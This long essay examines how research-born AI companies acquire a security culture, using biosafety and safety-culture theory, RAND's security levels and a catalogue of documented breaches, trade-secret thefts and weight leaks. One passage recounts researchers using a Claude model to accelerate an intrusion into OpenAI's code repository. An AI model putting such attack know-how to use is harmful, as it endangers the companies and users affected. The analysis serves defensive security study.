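# How research-born AI organizations acquire a security culture, with lessons from academic biosafety

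## Open research habits and the security AI organizations now need

Security culture is the shared habits and assumptions that determine whether people in an organization protect its assets from deliberate theft or misuse when no one is checking. Banks and weapons laboratories have had generations to develop one, while the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have had a few years. Several of these companies began as research groups, hired heavily from universities, and for a long time ran much like university departments. Staff published their findings, shared their code and could look at most of their colleagues' work.

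Google DeepMind started in London in 2010 as DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. All three now build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Foreign governments and criminals have good reason to want these models, and the habits of a university department do little to prevent theft.

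Academic biology is a useful precedent. University laboratories that grow dangerous microbes are also informal places where a senior scientist sets the rules, and governments, funders and universities have spent decades trying to change how people behave in them. That effort has produced a record of accident investigations, surveys and field trials that AI companies mostly still lack.

Most of the biological evidence concerns safety, though, rather than security. Safety is protection against accidents, where nobody wants the harm and the hazard does not adapt to the precautions. Security is protection against people who want to cause harm and will look for weaknesses in the precautions. In biology, biosafety covers accidental exposure to pathogens and their accidental release, as when a student jabs a thumb with a contaminated needle. Biosecurity covers theft and deliberate misuse, as when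 a student takes a vial home in a coat pocket.

Computer scientists use "safety" and "security" more loosely. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) adopts a definition under which a secure system stays dependable in the face of "malice, error, or mischance". This definition covers both safety and security, which hides a conflict between them. Publicizing a mistake helps colleagues avoid it, but publicizing a vulnerability helps attackers.

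### What the universities handed down

Prompt publication is the academic habit that outsiders know best. Machine-learning researchers usually post finished work within weeks, often before any journal has reviewed it, and strangers then look for flaws in it. Hall and colleagues describe the same practice among computer security specialists, who invite scrutiny, act on the feedback and share the findings so that others can avoid the same flaws. Citing the security writer Bruce Schneier, they caution that this works only if somebody examines the work.

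Allowing publication also helps AI organizations recruit. A young researcher's reputation rests on papers, so an employer that forbids them is asking for a real sacrifice. DeepMind benefited from allowing them. Sifted, a European technology news site, cited an analysis that credited the company with 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, ahead of Microsoft, Stanford and Berkeley.

Shared code helps researchers reproduce and compare results. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a free collection of standard environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, for testing learning programs. InfoQ's *OpenAI Gym* (2016) explained that scientists struggle to reproduce a result that depends on somebody's private toolkit, and that they cannot meaningfully compare two algorithms that ran in different environments.

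Within an organization, the counterpart of publication is broad access to colleagues' work. Researchers who can open any colleague's code, training logs and models can quickly reuse them and may spot bugs. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organization RAND, observe that improvements to training often have to be widely accessible within research teams before anyone can implement and refine them.

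Research groups also rely on informal trust. In a group small enough to have lunch together, people get logins without filling in a form, and nobody checks later who still has one. This is quick and free. OpenAI had 60 full-time staff according to an early mission statement, and at that size people can plausibly vouch for each other. In a company of thousands, the same habit means trusting people whom most of the staff don't know.

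The last habit that AI organizations inherited from universities is the autonomy of senior researchers. In a university, the principal investigator (PI) heads a research group and controls its money, staff and methods, and administrators seldom overrule a PI on how to run an experiment. AI companies hired PIs and their students, and OpenAI's first advisers included the professors Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio and Sergey Levine. This autonomy leaves decisions with those who understand the work, but it also gives a security officer little authority to tell a senior researcher to take a model off a laptop. In *Security*, a talk that the AI safety organization FAR.AI posted online, the speaker said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held models.

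Researchers who resist restrictions also have a respectable argument. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a sound military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Computer security specialists gradually adopted that view over decades. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding the design of a well-defended system may slow an attacker, but they warn that relying mainly on concealment breeds false confidence.

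Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument for openness about security measures, but it applies much less to what those measures protect. A company can publish how it guards a model and still keep the model to itself, just as an army could let the enemy capture its cipher machine as long as the key stayed secret. When the valuable thing is itself a design, such as an unpublished training method, the principle gives no reason to publish it.

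### Publication narrows, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 in a statement that could have come from a university (OpenAI, 2015). It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely across institutions. Its backers had committed $1 billion. Soon afterwards, when it had 60 people, OpenAI promised in its mission statement never to keep information private for private benefit, but it expected eventually to set up formal processes for keeping some work private.

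Open research habits faced their first real test on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, saying it was worried that the full model would be misused for fake news, impersonation and spam. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated responsible publication, and quoted its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

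Academics mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, noted that the field was usually very open about sharing trained models, and that many language researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention. OpenAI conceded that others could reproduce the work. It then released the model in stages, publishing a 345-million-parameter version in May 2019 and sharing larger ones with selected partners. In November, about nine months after first withholding the full model, OpenAI published it with its code, partly to help people detect text that GPT-2 had written.

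The technical report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 gave test results at length but omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI again cited safety as a reason, and this time it also cited competition.

Google DeepMind followed two years later. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication, meant to protect the company's competitive edge. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which drew on the same report, managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. These accounts rest on unnamed insiders, but they fit the wider trend. Stanford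 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading developers were disclosing less.

Much of this is commercial secrecy rather than growing security. Publication review controls only what a company releases under its own name, and a company could stop publishing altogether while its staff still carried models around on laptops. Secrecy can also hinder people who check on safety. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration at DeepMind's London offices over legally binding limits on what employees may say.

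The older habit of open research survives in places. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced a blog where the company's alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended, post early and unfinished work to get criticism. They compare the blog to a lab notebook.

### What there is to steal

An AI company has at least five kinds of asset to protect, and a thief would go about each one differently.

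**Model weights** are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) calls them the crown jewels of an AI organization because they are the product of everything it spent on data, computing power and research. A thief can run the model the same day without doing any research. The developer also cannot see how the stolen copy is used. NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly available models, noted that developers are less able to monitor a model on someone else's machine than one that users reach through a web interface.

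The large size of model weights does help the defender. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, at four bytes each, come to about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, but the leading models of 2026 are far bigger, and moving one leaves more of a trace. A company can also keep weights in only a few places. Under RAND's benchmark for its second security level, weights stay on servers and off laptops, which removes whole categories of attack.

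**Algorithmic secrets.** Unpublished methods that make a model cheaper to train or more capable take up little space. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who said some of the most important methods could leak in a casual conversation at a party. They also cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with the computers and engineers to use a stolen method can apply it to every later model.

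Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 routes of attack. Six were additions specific to algorithmic secrets, including former employees, people who draw researchers out in conversation, and people who look over someone's shoulder. A newer worry is that an in-house AI coding assistant may read the whole codebase and pass on a method to a colleague who has no permission to see it. The catalogue draws on a literature scan and the judgement of 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025, so it lists what specialists consider feasible and does not count actual thefts.

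Employers have few good ways to stop departing staff from taking knowledge with them. DeepMind has tried delaying their moves to rivals. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that the company bars some departing staff from joining competitors for months, and some senior researchers for a full year on pay.

**Unreleased models.** Companies increasingly hold systems that they consider too dangerous to sell widely. Google decided in September 2026 to keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). An intruder can exploit such a model without copying it, by querying it through a working staff account. Broad internal access makes this easy, and the theft looks like normal employee activity.

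Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters around it, but their testers need versions without those protections to learn what the model could do at worst. Anyone who gets into the test system can use the unprotected version, and the people with legitimate access may include contractors and outside evaluators as well as staff. Someone with some skill who steals the model's weights can get much the same result, though with more work, by retraining the model to stop refusing.

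**User data.** Every internet company has to protect user data, but most university researchers never had to. Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical worries, legal trouble and employers' confidential files. They can leak through a badly configured database, a careless supplier or an employee who reads them without permission. A leak harms customers, but the company keeps its copy of the data and its technical lead, so it has less self-interest in preventing this loss than with the other four.

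### Grading the organism and grading the attacker

Biologists match precautions to danger using four biosafety levels (BSLs), which are graded sets of laboratory practices and equipment. BSL-1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*; staff work at an open bench and wash their hands. BSL-2 is for organisms such as *Staphylococcus aureus*; staff restrict entry and use a ventilated cabinet for anything that might splash or spray. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and adds controlled airflow and double sets of doors. BSL-4 is for agents like Ebola virus, which are often fatal and hard to treat; staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the agents inside sealed cabinets.

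Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stricter the measures the company had to have in place before training or releasing it. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3, for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, required unusually strong security. Other developers wrote similar policies, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic had retired the AI Safety Level terms.

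The analogy between biosafety levels and Anthropic's AI safety levels has always been a little awkward. A biosafety level describes what a lab contains and how to keep it from escaping by accident. It doesn't measure how hard it would be for a determined thief to get in. In the United States, separate rules cover theft of the most dangerous pathogens, which the law calls select agents. Anthropic's levels instead combine protection against theft and protection against misuse by customers under a single number.

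RAND defines each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system protecting model weights can probably stop, regardless of what the model can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the scale and extend it to algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Approximate resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
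| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but already has access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber forces | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
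| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's claims about its security levels weaken towards the top of the scale. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most of its attackers, but for SL5 RAND claims only that someone could plausibly argue this. Outsiders mostly have to estimate which level a company has reached. RAND puts a disgruntled employee at the same level as a criminal syndicate because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures differ. An organization that runs on informal trust has usually thought much less about the employee than about the syndicate.

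To protect algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartments, so that nobody sees more than their own work requires. At the second level, teams do this informally, as a courtesy. The third level adds formal document labels, software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour, and a ban on using personal devices for research. By the fourth, the employer reviews publications, restricts foreign travel and expects staff to report certain relationships. At the fifth, the company might have to house people on site, and nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. That last rule is especially hard on a field where progress often comes from combining ideas across teams.

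The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed about the first two security levels. At higher levels, they disagreed about whether a particular organization's secrets were worth the disruption to productivity and collaboration. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it would be very disruptive.

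## Theories of how safety and security cultures form

Compartments, access rules and laptop bans protect a company only if its staff keep to them when they are busy. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers have argued for about forty years over why some workforces do this and others don't. Nearly all of them studied accidents in power stations, aircraft and oil installations, so an AI company has to ask how far their theories apply to theft.

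### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The phrase "safety culture" entered professional use through the inquiry into the April 1986 explosions at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), by the psychologist James Reason, recounts that the staff were running a test meant to improve safety, which other stations had refused because it required bypassing a reactor's safety systems. One plant manager told the chief investigator that a nuclear power station was only a big samovar. Chernobyl's operators had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid, and in the half hour before the explosions they disabled one safety system after another in the hope of finishing the test.

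An expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear energy, used the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but did not define it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that ensure safety issues come first and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". This definition leaves a lot open, because most of the difficulty is in deciding what is significant in a particular case, as the sociologist Susan Silbey notes in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), citing a study of four nuclear plants.

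The panel placed most emphasis on managers, who set the policy, fund it and decide whom to promote. Staff respond to what they see managers do. The panel warned against rewarding output alone, and against punishing people in ways that encourage them to hide mistakes. For an AI company, this implies that budgets and promotions will shape researchers' behaviour more than a security policy that senior managers never mention.

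The panel also wrote questions for organizations to ask themselves, including whether research organizations have a policy of regularly publishing results in peer-reviewed journals. Such a policy improves safety because reviewers catch errors that could otherwise end up in a reactor design, but a company with a secret training method should not have one.

### Assumptions and group leaders

The management scholar Edgar Schein divided culture into three layers. The top layer consists of visible practices, such as who wears a badge and who can open which folder. The middle layer consists of stated values, such as a policy that model weights stay on company servers. The bottom layer consists of assumptions so familiar that nobody states them, such as the belief that no colleague would steal. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's advice for reaching the bottom layer, which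 is to find where conduct contradicts the stated values and then work out what is driving the conduct. An investigator who finds model weights on a laptop should therefore ask why copying them seemed normal.

Schein thought that groups acquire their assumptions by solving problems. Open access and mutual trust worked well for small research groups, so an AI company may keep behaving like a university department for years after its written policies change. This is especially likely in teams that have never suffered a loss they know about.

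Groups can also adapt to the wrong goal. Reason gives the example of the Royal Navy between the 1860s and 1880s. Britain was at peace with the other major powers, and steam had left sailors with no sails to mend, so officers kept them busy polishing. A captain's promotion depended largely on how brightly the ship shone, and crews took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water. A company that promotes researchers purely for results should expect its access controls to weaken in a similar way.

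Studying culture in Schein's sense takes a long time because somebody has to watch people at work. A questionnaire is quicker. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published a 40-item measure of safety climate. Griffin and Curcuruto, in a review of the research, describe safety climate as a matter of workers' collective perceptions. Zohar tried his measure in 20 industrial organizations in Israel. Workers in the same company tended to agree with each other, and companies with better scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective.

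In later work, *Multilevel model of safety climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) reported that an organization's climate affected safety behaviour entirely through the climate of the work group. Groups within a single organization also differed, which they attributed to supervisors' discretion. This is discouraging for a company made up of research groups under strong-minded leaders, because its average climate score could look fine while one team ignores the rules, and that team's lapses could be enough for a thief to succeed.

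Safety climate also describes only one moment in time (Stricker, Gerweck and Meyer, 2019, *Measuring the Safety Climate of Academic Laboratories to Improve Safety Behaviours*). Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with two investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004. The survey results had been rather good and gave no warning of the near catastrophe, according to Le Coze (2019, *How safety culture can make us think*). This is a reason not to treat a good score as proof of safety, although one platform can't settle the value of surveys in general.

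### Reporting, blame and known gaps

James Reason pictures an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, some from mistakes people make at the time and others from earlier decisions by designers and managers. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they briefly line up. Culture matters so much here because it is the only influence that reaches every slice. A poor culture creates more holes and, worse, lets people leave known holes open.

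One of Reason's cases is the collapse of the British bank Barings. Its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office, but, as the treasurer later admitted, "there was always something else more pressing". A trader there had been hiding losses from them, so the case involves an insider threat as well as a safety failure.

Reason's remedy starts with collecting information about near misses and small errors, because serious accidents are too rare to learn from. This requires a reporting culture, in which people admit their mistakes. Designers of two successful aviation reporting schemes found that pilots and engineers report more readily when the scheme protects their identity, the forms are easy to fill in, useful feedback comes quickly, and the department that takes reports is separate from the one that disciplines people. Reason also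 wanted a learning culture, in which managers draw the right conclusions from this information and then make changes.

People report only if they trust the organization to treat them fairly, so Reason argues for a just culture instead of a blanket amnesty. The case of three aircraft technicians who each miss a dangerous crack in a fuselage at night illustrates when blame is fair. The first used the proper stand and bright lights and was unlucky. The second couldn't be bothered to use them and walked underneath with a torch. The third also used a torch, but only because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the aircraft was about to leave. The second technician deserves blame. The third broke the same rule, but Reason holds the company ultimately responsible because it had not supplied working equipment.

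Many people in research organizations work under conditions that make security rules hard to follow. A researcher may put a model on an unapproved machine because the approved storage is full and a deadline is hours away. Disciplining that researcher teaches everyone else not to report the storage problem.

Reason also doubted that managers can talk adults out of their beliefs. He thought it easier to change what people do, through controls and routines, and let their beliefs follow. If that is right, a company will improve security more by making the secure way of accessing a model the easiest way than by lecturing staff about espionage.

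### Drift, complexity and the reliability dispute

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but as the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to see the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In summarizing her work, Silbey stresses that people ordinarily think this way. Nobody could get through a working day without treating most events as examples of something familiar.

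Silbey gives another case, from the sociologist Thomas Beamish. Oil leaked into the Guadalupe Dunes in California for 38 years, and because the leak never stopped, people at the site regarded it as routine. They changed their minds when the oil appeared in the ocean. The equivalent in an AI company might be a shared password or a contractor's account that stays active after the contract ends. Either one looks safer with each month that passes without visible harm.

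In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful the staff are. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards add more parts that can interact unexpectedly. On this view, an AI company would do better to keep fewer copies of a model and connect it to fewer systems than to add more controls.

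High-reliability theorists, among them Karl Weick and Todd La Porte, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that seemed to run dangerous operations with very few failures. They credited backup systems, constant training, close attention to small signs of trouble, and the freedom of people on the spot to decide quickly. This theory is more encouraging for research organizations, which already leave decisions to the people closest to the work, because it implies that they could become secure without adopting a military-style hierarchy. However, carrier crews train together far more than machine-learning researchers do.

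The best-known test of high-reliability theory came from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who searched declassified records for near misses with American nuclear weapons. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four of them crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. The bomber was in the air because the United States kept armed bombers flying as a backup to its missiles, so a measure that the theory recommends had caused the danger. Defenders of the theory can reply that no accident ever caused a nuclear explosion, and that at Thule the bombs' safety design worked.

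Silbey also objects that the theory keeps changing. Early versions excluded learning by trial and error and required organizations to be isolated from outside pressure. Later versions treated both trial and error and outside influence as beneficial. A theory that fits opposite findings is not much use for prediction. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticize both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, partly for confusing reliability with safety. The distinction matters even more for security. A server that provides files to anyone with a valid password is reliable even when a thief is using the password. Backups of a model's weights also improve reliability, but they give a thief more places to find the weights.

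### Silbey's objection

Silbey mainly criticizes the phrase "safety culture" itself. She found almost nothing about power, conflicting interests or inequality in the literature that promotes it. Advocates usually measure culture through individual attitudes, often those of the people with the least authority, who then get the blame.

In 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named worker fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel asked why the workers were tired, and found that BP had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more staff. BP had also seen its rate of individual injuries falling and wrongly concluded that the plant's design and management were under control.

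The replies vary. Le Coze describes Andrew Hopkins as the most radical critic, since Hopkins would drop the term "safety culture" and discuss organizational culture and structure instead. Antonsen would keep the term but study power alongside culture. Frank Guldenmund considers fieldwork, questionnaires and practical improvement schemes complementary. The older texts also provide a defence. The 1991 IAEA report puts requirements for adequate funding and staff before any requirements for individuals, and Reason blames the employer for the broken stand.

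The objection is strongest against culture programmes that consist of surveys and slogans. It also needs some adjustment for AI companies, where the people most able to ignore a rule may be senior researchers whom the company is afraid of losing. Silbey's argument suggests that companies would monitor contractors and junior staff first, while the people with the widest access negotiated exceptions.

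### How theft differs from accidents

Reason borrows Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event": people work hard to produce a day on which nothing happens, then conclude that the work was unnecessary. Accidents are usually noticed, but a theft may not be, because a copied file is still where it was. A company may therefore carry on for years with growing and mistaken confidence in its habits. Vaughan's normalization of deviance should be stronger in security than in safety, because the bad outcome that eventually corrects engineers may never come to light.

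Attackers also adapt. Suppose that three layers of defence each have a gap on one day in ten. If the gaps occur independently, a random hazard can pass through all three on one day in a thousand. A thief who can slip through one layer, hide behind it and try the next every day will wait about ten days per layer, or roughly a month in all.

Secrecy can also keep organizations from learning from each other's accidents. Reason quotes a Soviet nuclear engineer, Grigori Medvedev, who said that for 35 years nuclear stations did not tell each other about their accidents, so nobody could learn from them. Sagan found that secrecy and rivalry among the American armed services had much the same effect. A security team has a better reason to keep quiet, because attackers read published reports. It can still tell the staff who need to know and publish after fixing the problem, but outsiders will learn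 less and learn it later.

A just culture is also harder to maintain, because an honest researcher and a thief may both copy a model to a personal drive, and both will call it a mistake. Leniency towards people who promptly report themselves still seems sensible, since concealment mostly helps the attacker, but someone has to verify their accounts.

The IAEA has tried to adapt its idea of safety culture to security. The definition of nuclear security culture in its *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* closely follows the wording for safety, except that it describes the culture as a means of supporting nuclear security and omits the words about an overriding priority. The IAEA's *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* (2021) presents security culture as a tool against both insiders and outsiders. *Cultivating Vigilance Culture* (Kader Ibrahim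 and Naz, 2024) counts 30 characteristics, including vigilance, and 120 indicators in the 2008 version of the IAEA's model.

Vigilance is a real addition to safety culture. The 1991 safety report lists questions for workers to ask before a task, including what could go wrong, but none about whether someone might want it to go wrong. Silbey would probably dislike the claim in IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008) that success ultimately depends on individuals, although policy makers come first in its list of those individuals. The harder problem is that indicators of this kind can measure whether staff challenge strangers and lock doors, but not how many thefts go undetected.

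### A clean year with 300 contractors

Suppose a company monitors 300 contractors for a year and catches nobody stealing. If each contractor has a chance *p* of stealing and being caught, the chance of catching nobody is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of detected theft is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases with no event, here 3/300.

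If monitoring catches only one thief in five, the upper bound on actual theft is five times the bound on detected theft, or about 5%. That would mean around 15 thieves among the company's 300 contractors in an average year. If monitoring catches one in twenty, the bound rises to about 20%. These are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero.

The calculation assumes that the contractors act independently, are equally likely to steal and are equally easy to catch. They would not be independent if a foreign intelligence service recruited several of them, and a skilled thief would be harder to catch than the rest. The least reliable number is the one in five. A company can estimate it by having trusted staff stage thefts and counting how many the monitors notice, but a professional spy will probably be harder to detect than a colleague. Even the 1% bound is not very reassuring for model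 weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

### What to look for in the evidence

Since clean records prove so little, the theories need predictions about things that people can observe. Five are worth checking.

1. Security habits within one organization will vary with the leader of each research group. If groups under careful and careless leaders behave alike, Zohar and Luria's finding does not carry over.
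2. New tools and permissions will change behaviour sooner than training sessions will, and attitudes will catch up afterwards. Lasting change from training alone would count against Reason.
3. Investigators of serious failures will usually find a weakness that insiders already knew about and had got used to, as Vaughan and Reason would expect. A run of failures through combinations of faults that nobody had foreseen would favour Perrow.
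4. Staff will report more of their own mistakes once the people who receive the reports have no say in discipline. If they stay silent anyway, fear of punishment was not the main obstacle.
5. Organizations will improve when somebody who can stop the work or withhold the money insists on it, and much less when leaders merely urge everyone to care. Silbey's argument would look weaker if an organization changed its habits without shifting any authority or resources.

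## Security failures on record at AI organizations

Eleven security failures at AI organizations between 2022 and 2026 are documented well enough to sort by cause. In each, either someone obtained something the organization meant to keep from them, or a barrier against theft or misuse was missing, whether or not anyone exploited the gap. The evidence comes from court files, anonymous staff, outside researchers and the companies themselves, so it is much more complete for some cases than for others.

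### Outside intrusion

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times made the break-in public, citing two anonymous people familiar with it, in a report that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives had told staff at a company meeting in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that no customer or partner information had been stolen and that the hacker seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

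Neither reason is very convincing for a company whose most valuable secrets include its methods. The hacker found those methods in staff conversations, one of the places where RAND's experts later expected algorithmic secrets to leak. A private hacker can also sell what he finds to a government.

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 for leaking other information, and called the dismissal political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but whatever the reason, colleagues who saw him complain to the board and later lose his job may have become less willing to complain themselves.

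Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in 2026 and then told the company how they had done it. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that they went from examining a first flaw to reaching an internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed a harmless change to the code as proof and avoided looking at anything sensitive. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents the case as a sign of how vulnerable the leading AI companies are.

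OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's report and paid a $6,500 reward. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI said the reward "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding", because the researchers had also exploited a flaw in another organization's software, which OpenAI's reward scheme did not cover. OpenAI has not publicly described its own flaw, so outsiders cannot tell how long an attacker could have exploited it. Reports also differ on how many employee accounts the researchers took over, with Bradbury saying one and The Hacker News saying several.

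AI made the work much faster. An older version of Anthropic's Claude helped the researchers find the first flaw but could not build a reliable attack from it. When Anthropic released a newer version, the researchers had a working attack overnight. With models like this one, an attack requires fewer people and less time than RAND assumed when it defined its security levels.

The entry also depended on standing access, meaning permission that stays on whether or not the holder needs it at the time. An employee had signed in to OpenAI's public help forum, and the same person's account for a coding tool had a permanent connection to the company's internal code. Such access is an ordinary convenience, but it can become dangerous even when nobody behaves recklessly.

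### Employees

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, stole confidential documents about the computers that train Google's AI models. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes more than two thousand pages on Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Ding uploaded them to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while he was discussing a post as chief technology officer at one Chinese company and setting up another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

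The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft. But according to the original indictment of March 2024, Google did not find the old uploads until late December 2023, about 19 months after the first one. It found them after learning that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

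The indictment also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building while Ding was in China, which made him appear to be at work. The colleague may have seen this as a small favour. In an organization with a strong security culture, someone asked to do this refuses and reports it.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, after deliberating for about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all seven espionage counts, so older accounts of the case are out of date, but the seven theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that any of Ding's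 colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government".

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. A sentence this light is probably of little help to a company that relies on criminal law to deter its staff from stealing.

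The other employee case is still an accusation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claims that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned, and later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets and trying to hide it. PPC Land reports that Li allegedly uploaded the files to personal storage on 25 July, three days before resigning to join OpenAI.

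No court has yet ruled on what Li did. heise online's *AI secrets* reported that a court had dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for the second time, while the suit against Li and an FBI investigation continued. The judge in the OpenAI suit thought the company had asked Li ordinary job-interview questions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she worried a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they ask applicants about past work.

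Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and, according to the complaint, had access to components across xAI's whole technology. Small research groups normally give such broad access, and it meant that one departing engineer could have taken almost anything. xAI filed suit about five weeks after the alleged upload, whereas Google took a year and a half to notice Ding's uploads. One plausible reason is that companies look hardest at people who have just resigned, and Ding did most of his copying long before he left.

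### Leaked weights

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. Within about a week, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

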